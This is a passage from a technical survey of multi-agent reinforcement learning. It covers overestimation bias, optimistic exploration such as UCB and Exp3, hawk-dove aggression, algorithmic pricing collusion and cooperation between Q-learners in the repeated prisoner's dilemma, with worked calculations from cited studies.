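The two networks' reward predictions changed sensibly during play, falling for the player the ball was traveling toward and rising for the opponent. But in most situations both networks predicted future rewards near 0.5. Two equally good players should win about as many points as they lose, so Tampuu and colleagues argued that a realistic prediction would be around zero. They attributed the high predictions to Q-learning's known bias and suggested double Q-learning as a remedy, but did not try it.

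The same numbers could arise without any maximization bias. For most of training, each agent made a random move 5% of the time. Q-learning estimates an agent's future rewards as though that agent will always make its best move, but the opponent's random moves remain part of the experience it learns from. So the left network estimates how well a flawless left player does against a right player who sometimes moves at random, and the right network estimates the reverse. Both estimates could be positive and accurate.

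This is consistent with the zero-sum scoring because the two Pong networks estimate values for different pairs of policies. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), a paper on training agents to beat a particular opponent, shows that one side's return in a zero-sum game is the negative of the other's when both are computed for the same pair. Nagarajan and colleagues use a definition of overestimation that compares an estimate with the true value of the greedy policy. By that definition, 0.5 is too high only if a greedy player would earn less than 0.5 against the opponent it trained with, including that opponent's random moves.

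As a rough estimate, suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the usual one for deep Q-networks on Atari games, a point ends every 200 steps, and the next one is 50 steps away. (The agents took 114 steps on average just to serve.) The discounted weight of all future points is then 0.99^50/(1 − 0.99^200), or about 0.70. For a prediction of 0.5 to be correct, the greedy player would have to win about 86% of the points.

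That seems like a lot for an opponent that moves at random one time in twenty. In test games, where only 1% of moves were random, competitive rallies still ended after about seven returns. Pairs trained to keep the ball in play averaged hundreds of returns with the same 1% of random moves. Difficult shots therefore probably ended many of the competitive points, and the random moves probably explain only part of the 0.5. A direct check would be to switch off one player's random moves, leave the other's at 5%, and compare the rewards with the predictions. Tampuu and colleagues compared the predictions only with zero.

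Under either explanation, both networks would be too optimistic about a match in which neither moves at random, since they can't both win on balance. But a double estimator could fix only the overestimation that comes from taking the maximum, because both of its estimates would learn from the same error-prone opponent.

Pong with its usual scoring can't show that overestimation leads to fighting, because no outcome harms both players. Tampuu and colleagues also tested other scoring rules, keeping the penalty for losing a point at −1 and lowering the reward for winning one from +1 to −1 in steps. With any reward below +1, two equal players lose on average per point, so both would be better off if nobody served. Play resumes only when the player who scored last serves, and in the tests an agent that never chose to serve would do so by accident after about 400 steps. The table gives some of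 their results, with the average payoff calculated from the scoring rule.

| Reward for winning a point | Average payoff per point for equal players | Returns per point | Steps before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.2 | 114 |
| 0.75 | −0.125 | 7.6 | 129 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 6.9 | 148 |
| 0.25 | −0.375 | 4.5 | 276 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.5 | −0.75 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −1 | −1 | 655 | 393 |

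At rewards of 0.75 and 0.5, the agents served much sooner than they would have by accident, so they chose to play a game in which equal players lose more than they gain. Overestimation would produce this behavior, just as it would keep the roulette player betting. So would a real advantage over an opponent that sometimes moves at random, since at a reward of 0.5, a player who wins more than two thirds of the points gains from serving. At a reward of 0 or less, playing can't bring a gain, and the agents stopped choosing to serve, so any overestimation was too weak to keep them playing.

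Tampuu and colleagues guessed that more accurate action values might have led to clear cooperation at higher rewards for scoring, and earlier in training. This would link overestimation to competitive behavior, but they did not test it.

### Overestimation in teams

Most other measurements come from agents that share a goal. In *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics*, Ackermann, Osa and colleagues (2019) studied MADDPG, a multi-agent version of the actor-critic method DDPG. During training, each agent's critic uses the observations and actions of all the agents, while each actor uses only its own agent's observations. They trained MADDPG on the Cooperative Navigation task and compared the critics' estimates with the discounted rewards from 200 test runs. MADDPG tended to overestimate, especially early in training. This did not happen in every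 run, but the runs with overestimation ended with significantly worse performance. A version that took the lower of two critics' estimates underestimated instead and earned more reward.

Ackermann and colleagues also ran the two methods against each other on four tasks that pit a team against a single adversary. The version with the lower estimate did better on three. It lost on the fourth, in which the team sends messages that the adversary tries to decode, and the team benefits from changing its code quickly. The researchers attributed the loss to another feature of that version, its less frequent policy updates, which slowed the team's adaptation. They reported the rewards on these tasks but not the overestimation or any measure of fighting, so the results don't show whether pessimism made the agents less aggressive.

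The most severe recorded case also involves cooperating agents. QMIX, a widely used method for training a team with a shared reward, gives each agent its own value estimates and uses a mixing network to combine them into one estimate for the team. The network's weights can't be negative, so raising an agent's estimate never lowers the team's. Pan, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, used QMIX to train three slow predators to catch a faster prey that had already learned to escape. The team's value estimates grew without bound and its performance collapsed, even though QMIX already used the Double DQN correction.

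Pan and colleagues then applied clipped double Q-learning, which takes the lower of two estimates, to each agent's values. The agents' own estimates grew more slowly, but the team's estimate still exploded because the mixing network gave them ever larger weights. When the researchers penalized large weights, the agents' own estimates grew instead. Combining the two methods also failed. Penalizing team estimates that strayed far from the discounted rewards the team had actually received stopped the runaway growth. Replacing the maximum with an average that favors high values removed the remaining overestimation.

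Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*, worked out why the weights matter so much. Suppose the team's estimate starts out correct, but the target is too high by Δ. A single training step with learning rate α then makes the team's estimate too high by about

2αΔ × (sum of the squared weights)

A weight here is how much the team's estimate rises when one agent's estimate rises by 1. With three agents, α = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the error is 0.6 if every weight is 1 and 2.4 if every weight is 2. The inflated estimate is then used to compute the next target.

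Overestimation grows with the number of agents. If each of n agents has K actions, the team's maximum is over K^n joint actions. In Pan and colleagues' example, every joint action is worth 0.5 and the estimates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the highest estimate averages K^n/(K^n + 1). With five actions each, that is 0.83 for one agent and 0.99 for three.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, proved an upper bound for errors that are normal and independent across joint actions. With N agents that have A actions each, and errors with standard deviation σ, the bias is at most

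σ √(2N ln A)

The bound grows with the square root of the number of agents. For two actions and σ = 1, it is 1.18 for one agent and 2.35 for four. If all the joint actions are equally good, the bias itself is 0.56 for one agent and 1.77 for four. Yang and colleagues restate an earlier result in which the bias grows in proportion to N. That result assumes that the errors lie in each agent's own estimates and that the mixing network adds them up with bounded weights.

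Ackermann and colleagues found no significant difference in relative overestimation between experiments with different numbers of agents. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because each MADDPG actor adjusts only its own action instead of searching all the joint actions for the highest estimate.

A hawk-dove player also picks only its own action, so it takes a maximum over two estimates however many rivals it has. The growth with team size therefore has little bearing on individuals who compete. It might apply to two opposing teams if each picks its joint plan by the highest estimate, but that is an inference from the mathematics.

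### Whether the error favors fighting

Overestimation changes an agent's behavior only if it is greater for some actions than for others, and none of these studies measured it separately for aggressive actions. Tampuu and colleagues tracked each network's highest estimate, and Ackermann and colleagues averaged estimates over states and actions drawn from the replay buffer.

The case for a larger error on fighting rests on the variance of its payoffs, but variance alone doesn't determine whether learners as a group will fight too much or too little. It inflates the estimate only for agents that start out lucky, while the hot stove effect leaves unlucky agents undervaluing hawk.

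The size of the error needed to change an agent's choice depends on how often its rival fights. With a prize of 4 and a cost of 10, hawk's expected payoff exceeds dove's by 2 − 5p, where p is the probability that the rival fights. At p = 0.4 the two payoffs are equal, so any error in hawk's favor makes the agent prefer to fight. As the last section showed, 47.5% of agents who know dove's value prefer hawk in this case after trying it four times.

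Now suppose the rival fights 95% of the time. Hawk is worth −2.65 and dove 0.1, so the agent prefers hawk only if it overestimates hawk by over 2.75 more than it overestimates dove. After four tries, this happens only if the rival yielded at least twice, which has a 1.4% chance. Sampling errors can easily cause a fight between rivals who have not yet settled on roles, but they rarely make an agent challenge a rival with a record of fighting.

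### How quickly fights correct the estimate

A fight gives both sides immediate evidence that fighting is harmful to them. In the first section's example, one fight lowered the agent's estimate for fighting from 12.5 to 12.075. A second fight has a target of −3 + 0.9 × 12.075 = 7.87 and lowers the estimate to 11.65, which is below the 11.8 for yielding. The agent therefore switches to yielding after two mistaken fights, and a rival that started with the same estimates switches at the same time.

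*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports a similar pattern in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The paper simulates two epsilon-greedy Q-learners 100 times for each of several payoff settings. When both agents switch to defecting, their estimated value of defecting falls almost immediately, and they return to cooperating. In the long run they cooperate much of the time, but only when the gains from joint cooperation are large. The pull away from mutual harm should be stronger in hawk-dove because, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, yielding is the better reply to an opponent who fights.

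In both examples, the agents use small value tables and meet often. A deep Q-network that trains on a large replay buffer will take longer to notice that its rival has started to fight back, because its new experience is mixed with older experience. Correcting the estimate quickly also doesn't help if the first fight is ruinous.

### When one side learns to yield

The hardest part of the argument to defend is that both agents keep overvaluing fighting at the same time. In the hawk-dove game, the more one player fights, the less the other gains by fighting. Suppose only the first agent overvalues fighting, and so always fights. Its rival earns −3 by fighting and 0 by yielding, so an accurate learner will yield, and the fights stop. The first agent then wins the whole prize of 4 every time, which is worth 40 over endless meetings at γ = 0.9. Its estimate of 12.5 was slightly too high against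 a rival playing the mixed equilibrium and is now far too low.

Deep Q-learners can settle into aggressive and yielding roles. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, put two deep Q-networks on a 64-by-64 grid where each had to cross to the opposite edge. Each agent got a reward for arriving, a large penalty for colliding, and a small penalty for every step. The agents started face to face in one layout, and their paths crossed at right angles in the other. The payoffs resemble those of the hawk-dove game, because going straight is best if the other agent makes way but leads to a collision if it doesn't.

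In both layouts, one agent learned to go straight, while the other learned to step aside in the first layout and to wait in the second. The starting positions were symmetric, and the agent that found the reward first became the hawk. This fits the idea that early success makes an agent aggressive, but the other agent adapted to the hawk.

These agents were basic deep Q-networks, which van Hasselt and colleagues found to overestimate action values substantially in some Atari games. If they overestimated here too, they still did not get stuck colliding with each other. But Reddi and Vinnicombe did not report how accurate the estimates were or how often the agents collided during training, so the agents may have collided many times before they settled.

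The dominance hierarchies that Rachum and colleagues found in Chicken solve the same problem for a group. When a pair has a settled order, the dominant agent gains 5 per meeting and the subordinate loses 2, for a total of 3. At the mixed equilibrium, each would lose about 0.77 per meeting on average. The subordinate would do better there, but it can't reach that equilibrium by challenging a rival that always fights, because both usually lose 10 when it does. The higher-ranked agents thus enforce the order without any rule requiring it.

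The order can also outlast the agents that created it. When the researchers put two trained agents in a group with four untrained ones, a median of 80% of the relationships among the untrained agents matched the original hierarchy, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Preliminary runs with higher learning rates were less stable, and agents held one rank for a while before moving to another.

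Because these agents learned by a policy gradient method, the collision experiment is better evidence about Q-learners, though it is much smaller.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared how often otherwise identical agents fight when trained with ordinary, double and pessimistic estimators in hawk-dove, Chicken or a resource-gathering game. Existing studies either hold the estimator fixed or use a game in which aggression has a different meaning.

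In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained independent deep Q-networks in a game called Gathering, where players collect apples. They varied conditions such as how plentiful resources were and showed how competition over resources can lead to conflict. All the agents used deep Q-networks, so the study doesn't isolate the estimator's effect. *Learning to Play against Any Mixture of Opponents* (2020) uses a version of Gathering in which players can also hit each other with a beam that briefly removes the target. Its agents learn with Double DQN, but the paper doesn't compare them with an ordinary deep Q-network in that game, and their opponents never learn.

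The number of attacks alone does not show that agents overestimate the value of attacking, because attacking can be the better choice. *Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the number of attacks in a game with 20 agents and 12 pieces of food, where attacking another agent gives a higher reward than eating. Ordinary deep Q-networks attacked each other often, while agents that shared information with their neighbors attacked much less and got higher average rewards. But an agent with accurate values might also attack in that game if it expected the others to attack. The paper compares ways of sharing information and does not compare ways of estimating values.

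The closest experiment to the missing one replaced Q-learning with double Q-learning in a public goods game, where players choose whether to pay into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor r and splits it equally among the group, so players who pay nothing still get a share. In *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol*, Xie and Szolnoki (2025) simulated 40,000 players on a square grid, each playing in five groups of five. A player's reward combined its game payoff with its reputation, which rose when it contributed and fell when it didn't. How much players paid in also depended on the reputation of the group's organizer.

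Double Q-learning led to markedly more cooperation than ordinary Q-learning when r was below 3, but the difference was negligible at higher values. When the researchers held reputations fixed, ordinary Q-learning produced slightly more cooperation in some settings. They set this result aside because fixed reputations are unrealistic.

The values of cooperating and defecting can be close enough in this game for a small error to change which one an agent prefers. At r = 2 and a low weight on reputation, the double Q-learners that had just defected valued cooperating at 17.34 and defecting at 17.69 on average. But Xie and Szolnoki did not compare either method's estimates with true values, so they did not show that less overestimation caused the extra cooperation.

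Their version of double Q-learning differs from the ordinary method in other ways. Each table proposes its best action, and the player takes the proposal with the higher value, so one inflated entry in either table can still decide what the player does. The learning rate was 0.8, and each experience updated only one table. After two tries of an action, an ordinary Q-learner's old estimate has a weight of 4%, while in the double version it still has an average weight of 36% in each table. The extra cooperation could therefore come from slower forgetting. A public goods game is also a poor model of a fight, because in its standard form a player does better by keeping its money even when everyone else does the same, whereas a hawk that meets another hawk would have done better to yield.

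## Optimism as an exploration strategy against opponents who react

An agent can attack a rival without overvaluing fighting, because some exploration rules make it try actions it knows little about. For an agent that has nearly always yielded, fighting is one of those actions. These rules have strong guarantees when the payoffs follow fixed odds, as with a slot machine, but the odds aren't fixed when a rival remembers earlier attacks.

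### The upper confidence bound

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) surveys the simplest setting for these rules, in which there are no states and an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. It describes optimism in the face of uncertainty as a general heuristic. The agent considers every environment plausible given its data, picks the one most favorable to itself, and takes the action that would be best there.

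Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods do this by computing an index for each action and taking the action with the highest index. In UCB1, the version that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyzed, the index at meeting t is

average payoff + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. The square root is the bonus. It shrinks each time the agent tries the action and grows slowly while the agent does something else. An untried action has an infinite index, so the agent tries everything at least once.

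The formula assumes payoffs between 0 and 1. Hawk-dove payoffs run from −3 to 4, a range of 7, so the bonus must be seven times as large. Suppose that by meeting 100 an agent has fought four times, with an average payoff of −1.25, and yielded 95 times, with an average of 1.2. The index is −1.25 + 10.6, or about 9.4, for hawk and 1.2 + 2.2, or 3.4, for dove, so the agent fights. A greedy agent with the same record would never fight again, so this kind of bonus can counter the hot stove effect.

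Optimism works in a fixed environment because a hopeful guess is either right or soon corrected. If fighting isn't the better action, each attack adds a disappointing payoff to the average and shrinks the bonus. In Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's proof, the agent takes a worse action only if the best action's index has fallen below that action's true value, the worse action's average is too high by more than its bonus, or the agent has tried the worse action too few times. With the index above, the first two conditions each have a probability of at most 1/t³ at meeting t, and the third stops being true after enough tries.

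The usual measure of success is regret, the reward the agent gives up by not always taking the best action. UCB1's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of meetings, and no method that does well on all problems of this kind can achieve slower growth. Against a rival who fights at random 60% of the time, hawk is worth 1 less than dove, and UCB1's bound allows up to about 5,400 attacks in the first million meetings, or roughly one in 185.

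### An exploration bonus is not maximization bias

An exploration bonus and maximization bias can both make an agent fight more than its evidence justifies, but van Hasselt and colleagues warn against confusing them. Optimistic methods add the bonus to actions whose values are uncertain, before the agent tries them. Maximization bias appears only after the agent has updated its estimates, and they call the result "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". They credit Thrun and Schwartz with noticing that the bias can get in the way of learning, whereas a bonus helps.

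The four tries of hawk in an earlier section show how a UCB bonus differs from maximization bias. The greedy agents that kept fighting valued hawk at 2.73 on average, but the estimate alone didn't show that it rested on four lucky meetings. A UCB agent stores its average and its number of tries separately, so it can always compute how much of the index is bonus. Unlike maximization bias, the bonus also goes to lucky and unlucky agents alike, including those whose rival fought all four times.

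A double estimator would therefore reduce maximization bias but leave a bonus in place, because the designer put it there on purpose.

### A rival who yields five times

The guarantee for UCB1, like the convergence proof for Q-learning, depends on fixed outcome probabilities. When an opponent reacts, the agent's own attacks change the probabilities it is trying to estimate.

Suppose the rival yields until the agent has attacked it five times, then fights in every later meeting. An agent using UCB1 attacks in five of the first eight meetings and wins the full prize each time. Once the rival starts to fight, hawk's average falls slowly because it still includes those five wins. Over the first 1,000 meetings, the agent attacks 63 times, and 58 of those attacks end in mutual fights. If the rival had fought from the start, the agent would have attacked 46 times, so the five easy wins lead to 12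 extra fights.

| Policy over 1,000 meetings | Attacks | Mutual fights | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Attack four times, then always yield | 4 | 0 | 2,008 |
| UCB1 | 63 | 58 | −148 |
| Always fight | 1,000 | 995 | −2,965 |

UCB1 eventually corrects its estimate of the value of fighting, as it would in a fixed environment. By then the correction helps little, because the rival now fights whatever the agent does and yielding earns 0 instead of 2. Most of the loss comes from the fifth attack, which appeared to succeed.

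### Exp3 and what regret leaves out

Other methods make no assumption about where the payoffs come from. The standard example is Exp3, from *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002). It uses losses between 0 and 1, so in the hawk-dove game a win of 4 becomes a loss of 0 and a mutual fight becomes a loss of 1.

1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions.
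2. Draw an action at random from these probabilities and observe its loss.
3. Divide the loss by the probability of having drawn that action, and add the result to the action's running total. Leave the other totals alone.
4. Make each action's new probability proportional to e^(−η × total), where η sets the speed of learning, and go back to step 2.

Dividing by an action's probability makes up for the meetings in which the agent didn't take it. A mutual fight adds 2 to hawk's total if the agent was fighting half the time, and 10 if it was fighting a tenth of the time. Averaged over the agent's random choice, each action's total rises by exactly its loss in every meeting.

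With K actions and n meetings, a suitable η keeps the expected regret below √(2nK ln K) for any sequence of payoffs. For 1,000 meetings of the hawk-dove game, this is about 369 points. Regret here is the shortfall against the best single action, given the moves the rival actually made. The bound requires a randomized learner. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that for any deterministic learner, including UCB1, some sequence of losses between 0 and 1 causes a regret of at least n/2, because an opponent who can simulate the learner can always make whichever action it picks the wrong one. In the hawk-dove game the rival can only fight or yield, but by predicting and matching the learner's move in every meeting, it can cause a regret of at least 1,200 points in 1,000 meetings.

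Exp3 wouldn't necessarily do better than UCB1 against the rival who yields five times. Its guarantee allows an average of up to 126 mutual fights in 1,000 meetings, compared with UCB1's 58. Exp3's advantage is that its guarantee still holds if the rival changes its behavior again or tries to exploit the learner.

Regret has a more basic weakness when the rival reacts, because it treats the rival's moves as fixed. In the example, the rival yielded in eight meetings and fought in 992. Against those moves, an agent that always yielded would have earned 16, so UCB1's regret is only 164. But if the agent had always yielded, the rival would never have started fighting, and the agent would have earned 2,148 more than UCB1 did. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the interpretation of regret ambiguous here, because different actions would have changed the payoffs available.

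Low regret can even rule out the better outcome. If a rival copies the agent's previous move and the agent always yields, the rival yields too, and both earn 2 per meeting. Attacking would have earned 4 against those same yielding moves, so the agent's regret grows by 2 per meeting. A learner whose average regret shrinks to zero therefore can't settle into always yielding. It has to keep attacking, even though the rival answers each attack with one of its own.

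### Keeping bounds on joint actions

Hawk's average payoff changes whenever the rival changes its behavior, but the payoff when both sides fight is always −3. An agent that can see the rival's moves can therefore estimate the value of each joint action (its own move combined with the rival's), and these values stay fixed when the rival's behavior changes.

In a two-player Markov game, both players' actions together determine the rewards and the next state. For each state and joint action, an optimistic algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on one player's total future reward, and it narrows the gap as the players try that joint action more often. In a zero-sum game, one player's lower bound is the other's upper bound with the sign reversed, so each player can plan with the bounds that are optimistic for it. The players follow an equilibrium computed from the bounds, then update the bounds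 from the results. Once the bounds are close together in the states the players reach, neither player can gain much by switching to another policy.

These guarantees usually cover the case where the algorithm controls both players. If it controls only one, the natural standard is the most that player can guarantee itself against the worst possible opponent. That is a sensible target in a zero-sum game, but in the hawk-dove game it is 0, which an agent can get by always yielding. The bounds also remove uncertainty about the rules of the game but not about the rival. An agent that knew all four hawk-dove payoffs exactly would still not know that a fifth attack makes this rival start fighting, unless the state included a count of past attacks.

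Other algorithms don't need to track joint actions. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) note in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* that when all players use no-regret methods such as Exp3, their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a classical result that V-learning, a decentralized algorithm, extends to Markov games. In such an equilibrium, no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action if the others' play stayed the same.

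That allows frequent fighting. In the hawk-dove game, an outcome can still qualify when both sides fight in 25% of meetings and one side fights while the other yields in the rest. If the sides win equally often, each earns 0.75 per meeting, compared with 1.2 at the mixed equilibrium, where both fight in only 16% of meetings.

### Two optimistic sellers

The best evidence on optimistic learners that face each other comes from simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) had two sellers set prices with UCB algorithms. Each seller saw only its own profit and behaved as though it were the only seller, treating the effect of its rival's price as random noise. The competitive price was 0.40, and the price that maximized the sellers' joint profit was 0.80. After two million periods, the median price was 0.47 when random noise in profits was largest and 0.75 when it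 was smallest. The 0.75 median was statistically indistinguishable from the joint-profit price.

This happened because the sellers ended up running their price experiments at the same time. With little noise, two identical algorithms get similar results and so try similar prices next. A seller tends to test a low price just when its rival does, so it never finds out how much it would gain by undercutting a rival whose price stays high. In the runs with the least noise, the two sellers finished within a cent of each other 69% of the time, compared with 3% in the noisiest runs. When Hansen and colleagues replaced UCB with epsilon-greedy, whose random moves break the link between the sellers, the median price stayed at about 0.41.

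They also proved the extreme case, with two possible prices and no noise. After the first two periods, the algorithms have identical records, whether or not their first prices matched. The algorithms therefore choose the same price in every later period, and the share of periods with the low price shrinks to zero.

This argument carries over to the hawk-dove game, although that is an inference the researchers did not test. Two identical UCB1 learners that start together would both fight or both yield in every meeting from the third onward, so they would learn that fighting earns −3 and yielding earns 2. By the same calculation as before, they would fight about 20 times in their first 1,000 meetings and yield in almost all the others, earning more than at the mixed equilibrium. They would keep yielding because each badly undervalues fighting, which earns 4 against a rival that yields.

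Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, worked out when this happens in the prisoner's dilemma. What matters is how often the other player makes the same move at the same time. For the hawk-dove game, the same reasoning says that yielding looks better to an agent when

2 × (share of its yields that the rival matched) + 7 × (share of its fights that the rival matched) > 4

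If the two sides choose independently, this condition reduces to the rival fighting more than 40% of the time. If they always move together, the left side is 9, and yielding looks much better to the agent than it would if the rival never changed its move.

Douglas and colleagues proved that two copies of the same deterministic learner always end up cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, and that two epsilon-greedy learners with a constant ε never do in the long run. Cooperation was less common when the deterministic learners differed. When two UCB learners had different exploration settings, 41.3% of 73,000 simulated games ended in cooperation. When one learner started up to 99 rounds before the other, 37.7% of 71,000 did. Small changes in the payoffs could switch the outcome, so a designer could hardly rely on cooperation.

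Bichler and colleagues reached a more skeptical conclusion about pricing. They tested UCB, epsilon-greedy, a version of Exp3 and Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. Only UCB playing against itself kept prices well above the competitive level, and its results varied a lot from run to run. Mixing two different algorithms lowered prices to about the competitive level, and the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. They also proved that a class of methods including standard Exp3 converges to roughly competitive prices in three common market models.

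Their proof repeatedly rules out prices that no sensible seller would choose, until only the competitive price or its neighbor is left. In the hawk-dove game this rules out neither action, because each is the best reply to the other. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how often two Exp3 learners would fight. No-regret learning also doesn't guarantee competitive prices when the other seller responds optimally, or nearly so, to the learner. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that prices then rise far above the competitive level.

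A seller can avoid the misleading experiments by including its rivals' prices in its model. *Online Price Competition under Generalized Linear Demands* (2025) does this with a UCB rule that estimates a seller's revenue from all the prices in the market.

### Attacks that can't be undone

UCB1's guarantees limit how often the agent takes worse actions and how much reward it loses by doing so. They assume that the agent faces the same choice after a bad action as it did before. That may hold when a customer ignores an unappealing advertisement, but an attack on a rival can change how the rival behaves from then on or end the relationship.

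Suppose the rival has always yielded, but one attack may make it fight in every later meeting. The attack earns 4 instead of 2, a gain of 2. If the rival starts fighting, the agent loses 2 in every later meeting, a total loss worth 18 today at a discount factor of 0.9. A single attack therefore lowers the expected return if the chance of provoking the rival is above one in nine. UCB1's index has no term for this chance, so it counts the attack as a payoff of 4 and raises the average for fighting.

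Repeated exploration adds to the danger because UCB1 never completely stops trying any action. If each mutual fight has a 1% chance of ending the relationship for good, the 58 fights in the earlier example have a 44% chance of ending it. With a bonus half as large, the agent would have fought less but taken longer to detect that a rival had started to yield again.

An agent that tracks states could in principle learn that attacking makes a rival hostile and that this state has low value. But optimistic exploration gives a high provisional value to states the agent hasn't visited, including the one in which the rival is hostile. This bonus draws the agent toward provoking the rival and disappears only after the agent has experienced the rival's hostility.

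## Starting values, exploration and learning rates in repeated games

A designer can also make an agent optimistic without a bonus by giving it high starting estimates. An untried action keeps its high estimate until the agent tries it and learns its value. The most exact results on how this affects two agents learning against each other come from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where optimistic estimates can lead both to stop defecting.

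### The prisoner's dilemma, with and without memory

Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, used these payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, −0.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating with a defector earns −0.5 instead of 1, so neither player can escape mutual defection alone.

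A Q-learner without memory keeps two estimates, one for each action. With one step of memory, its state is what both players did in the previous round. There are four such states, so it keeps eight estimates and can react to the other player's last action.

In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) identify the policies that can last between two Q-learners. They call a policy a fixed point if two players who follow it and value their actions correctly have no reason to change.

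| Policy | After both cooperated | After only one cooperated | After both defected | Fixed point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Yes |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Yes |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Yes |
| Lose-shift | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | No |

Win-stay lose-shift repeats the last action after a payoff of 2 or 2.5 and switches after a payoff of 1 or −0.5. If one player defects by accident, both defect in the next meeting and then cooperate again. Under grim trigger, the same accident ends cooperation until both players happen to cooperate in the same meeting.

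Always defecting is a fixed point for any discount factor γ, but the other two strategies are fixed points only if γ is high enough. A player who defects once against win-stay lose-shift gets rewards of 2.5 and then 1, instead of 2 and 2, before cooperation resumes. Defecting therefore lowers the player's discounted return if γ is above 0.5. A learner without memory can't punish a defection, and no fixed point exists in which it values cooperating above defecting.

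### From always defecting to cooperating

Bertrand and colleagues asked whether learners that start out always defecting can reach win-stay lose-shift. They studied self-play, in which both players act from one shared table of estimates. In the simplest version, the players don't explore, both have just defected, and defecting has the higher estimate in every state.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the payoffs are those above. Endless mutual defection is then worth 10 and endless mutual cooperation 20. A pair that alternates between the two, starting with defection, gets 14.74. The theorem guarantees that the learners reach win-stay lose-shift if their starting values meet these conditions:

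- Cooperating after mutual defection starts between 10 and 14.74.
- Cooperating after mutual cooperation starts between 14.74 and 20, and above the starting value of defecting after mutual defection.

For example, suppose the learning rate is 0.1. After mutual defection, the table starts with 14 for defecting and 13 for cooperating. After mutual cooperation, it starts with 18 for defecting and 17 for cooperating.

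1. Both players defect, and each reward of 1 moves the estimate of 14 closer to 10. After 29 meetings it is below 13.
2. Both players now cooperate and earn 2. In the next meeting they defect again, because 18 is still higher than 17, and so they alternate. This is the lose-shift policy. Three rounds of it bring the 18 below 17.
3. The players now cooperate after mutual cooperation too. The estimate of 17 rises toward 20, and they never defect again.

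If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection had started below 10, the estimate for defecting would have settled above it and the players would never have tried cooperating. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation had started below 14.74, they would have kept alternating. Bertrand and colleagues use the upper limit of 20 to make sure the players keep cooperating. A higher estimate would fall as actual rewards came in, and might drop below the estimate for defecting again.

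Against a player who always defects, cooperating after mutual defection is worth only −0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5. The starting value of 13 therefore overestimates cooperation under the policy the players begin with, and this overestimate gets them out of mutual defection. It works because both players use the same table, so they cooperate in the same meeting. A player who cooperated alone would earn −0.5 instead of 2.

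The theorem is weaker with exploration. If the learning rate α and the exploration rate ε are small enough, the learners reach win-stay lose-shift or lose-shift with high probability, in a number of meetings proportional to 1/α. Lose-shift is only partly cooperative, since two players who follow it defect in every other meeting.

In simulations of 2,000 meetings, run 100 times for each setting, smaller learning rates and smaller values of ε made cooperation more likely. At ε = 0.2 the learners never cooperated, because win-stay lose-shift is no longer a fixed point when players make that many random moves. A deep Q-network also reached win-stay lose-shift, after about 6,000 training steps. The researchers could not set the network's starting values directly, so they first trained it against a random opponent. This opponent cooperates half the time, which raises the network's estimates above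 what it would earn against a defector.

The proofs depend on the shared table. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which learners with separate tables still cooperated most of the time, though they kept switching between policies.

### Q-traps

Compte studied learners with separate tables, no memory and no optimism. Their estimate for cooperating started slightly below the value of endless mutual defection, so they did not meet the equivalent of Bertrand and colleagues' first condition. These learners can get stuck in what Compte calls a Q-trap, where the action with the highest estimate keeps the agent in a bad situation.

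A Q-trap can arise with only one learner. In Compte's first example, the opponent is a fixed machine with a friendly and a hostile state, which the agent can't see. Defecting tends to make the machine hostile, and it can become friendly again only when the agent cooperates, with a 5% chance each time. An agent that always cooperated would earn about 1.58 per meeting. Q-learners that started against a hostile machine earned between 0.88 and 1.05, whatever their learning and exploration rates. When they cooperated to explore, the machine was usually hostile, so their estimate of the value of cooperating fell further.

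Two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma must both cooperate in the same meeting to escape mutual defection. At ε = 0.1, a learner whose higher-valued action is defecting cooperates by chance in 5% of meetings, so both cooperate in only one meeting out of 400. When one learner cooperates, the other defects 95% of the time. The cooperator then earns −0.5 and the defector 2.5, which shifts both learners' value estimates in favor of defecting.

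Compte ran 90 simulations of 10,000 meetings for each setting, starting from mutual defection. The table shows how often the learners escaped mutual defection at some point, with their average payoff in brackets.

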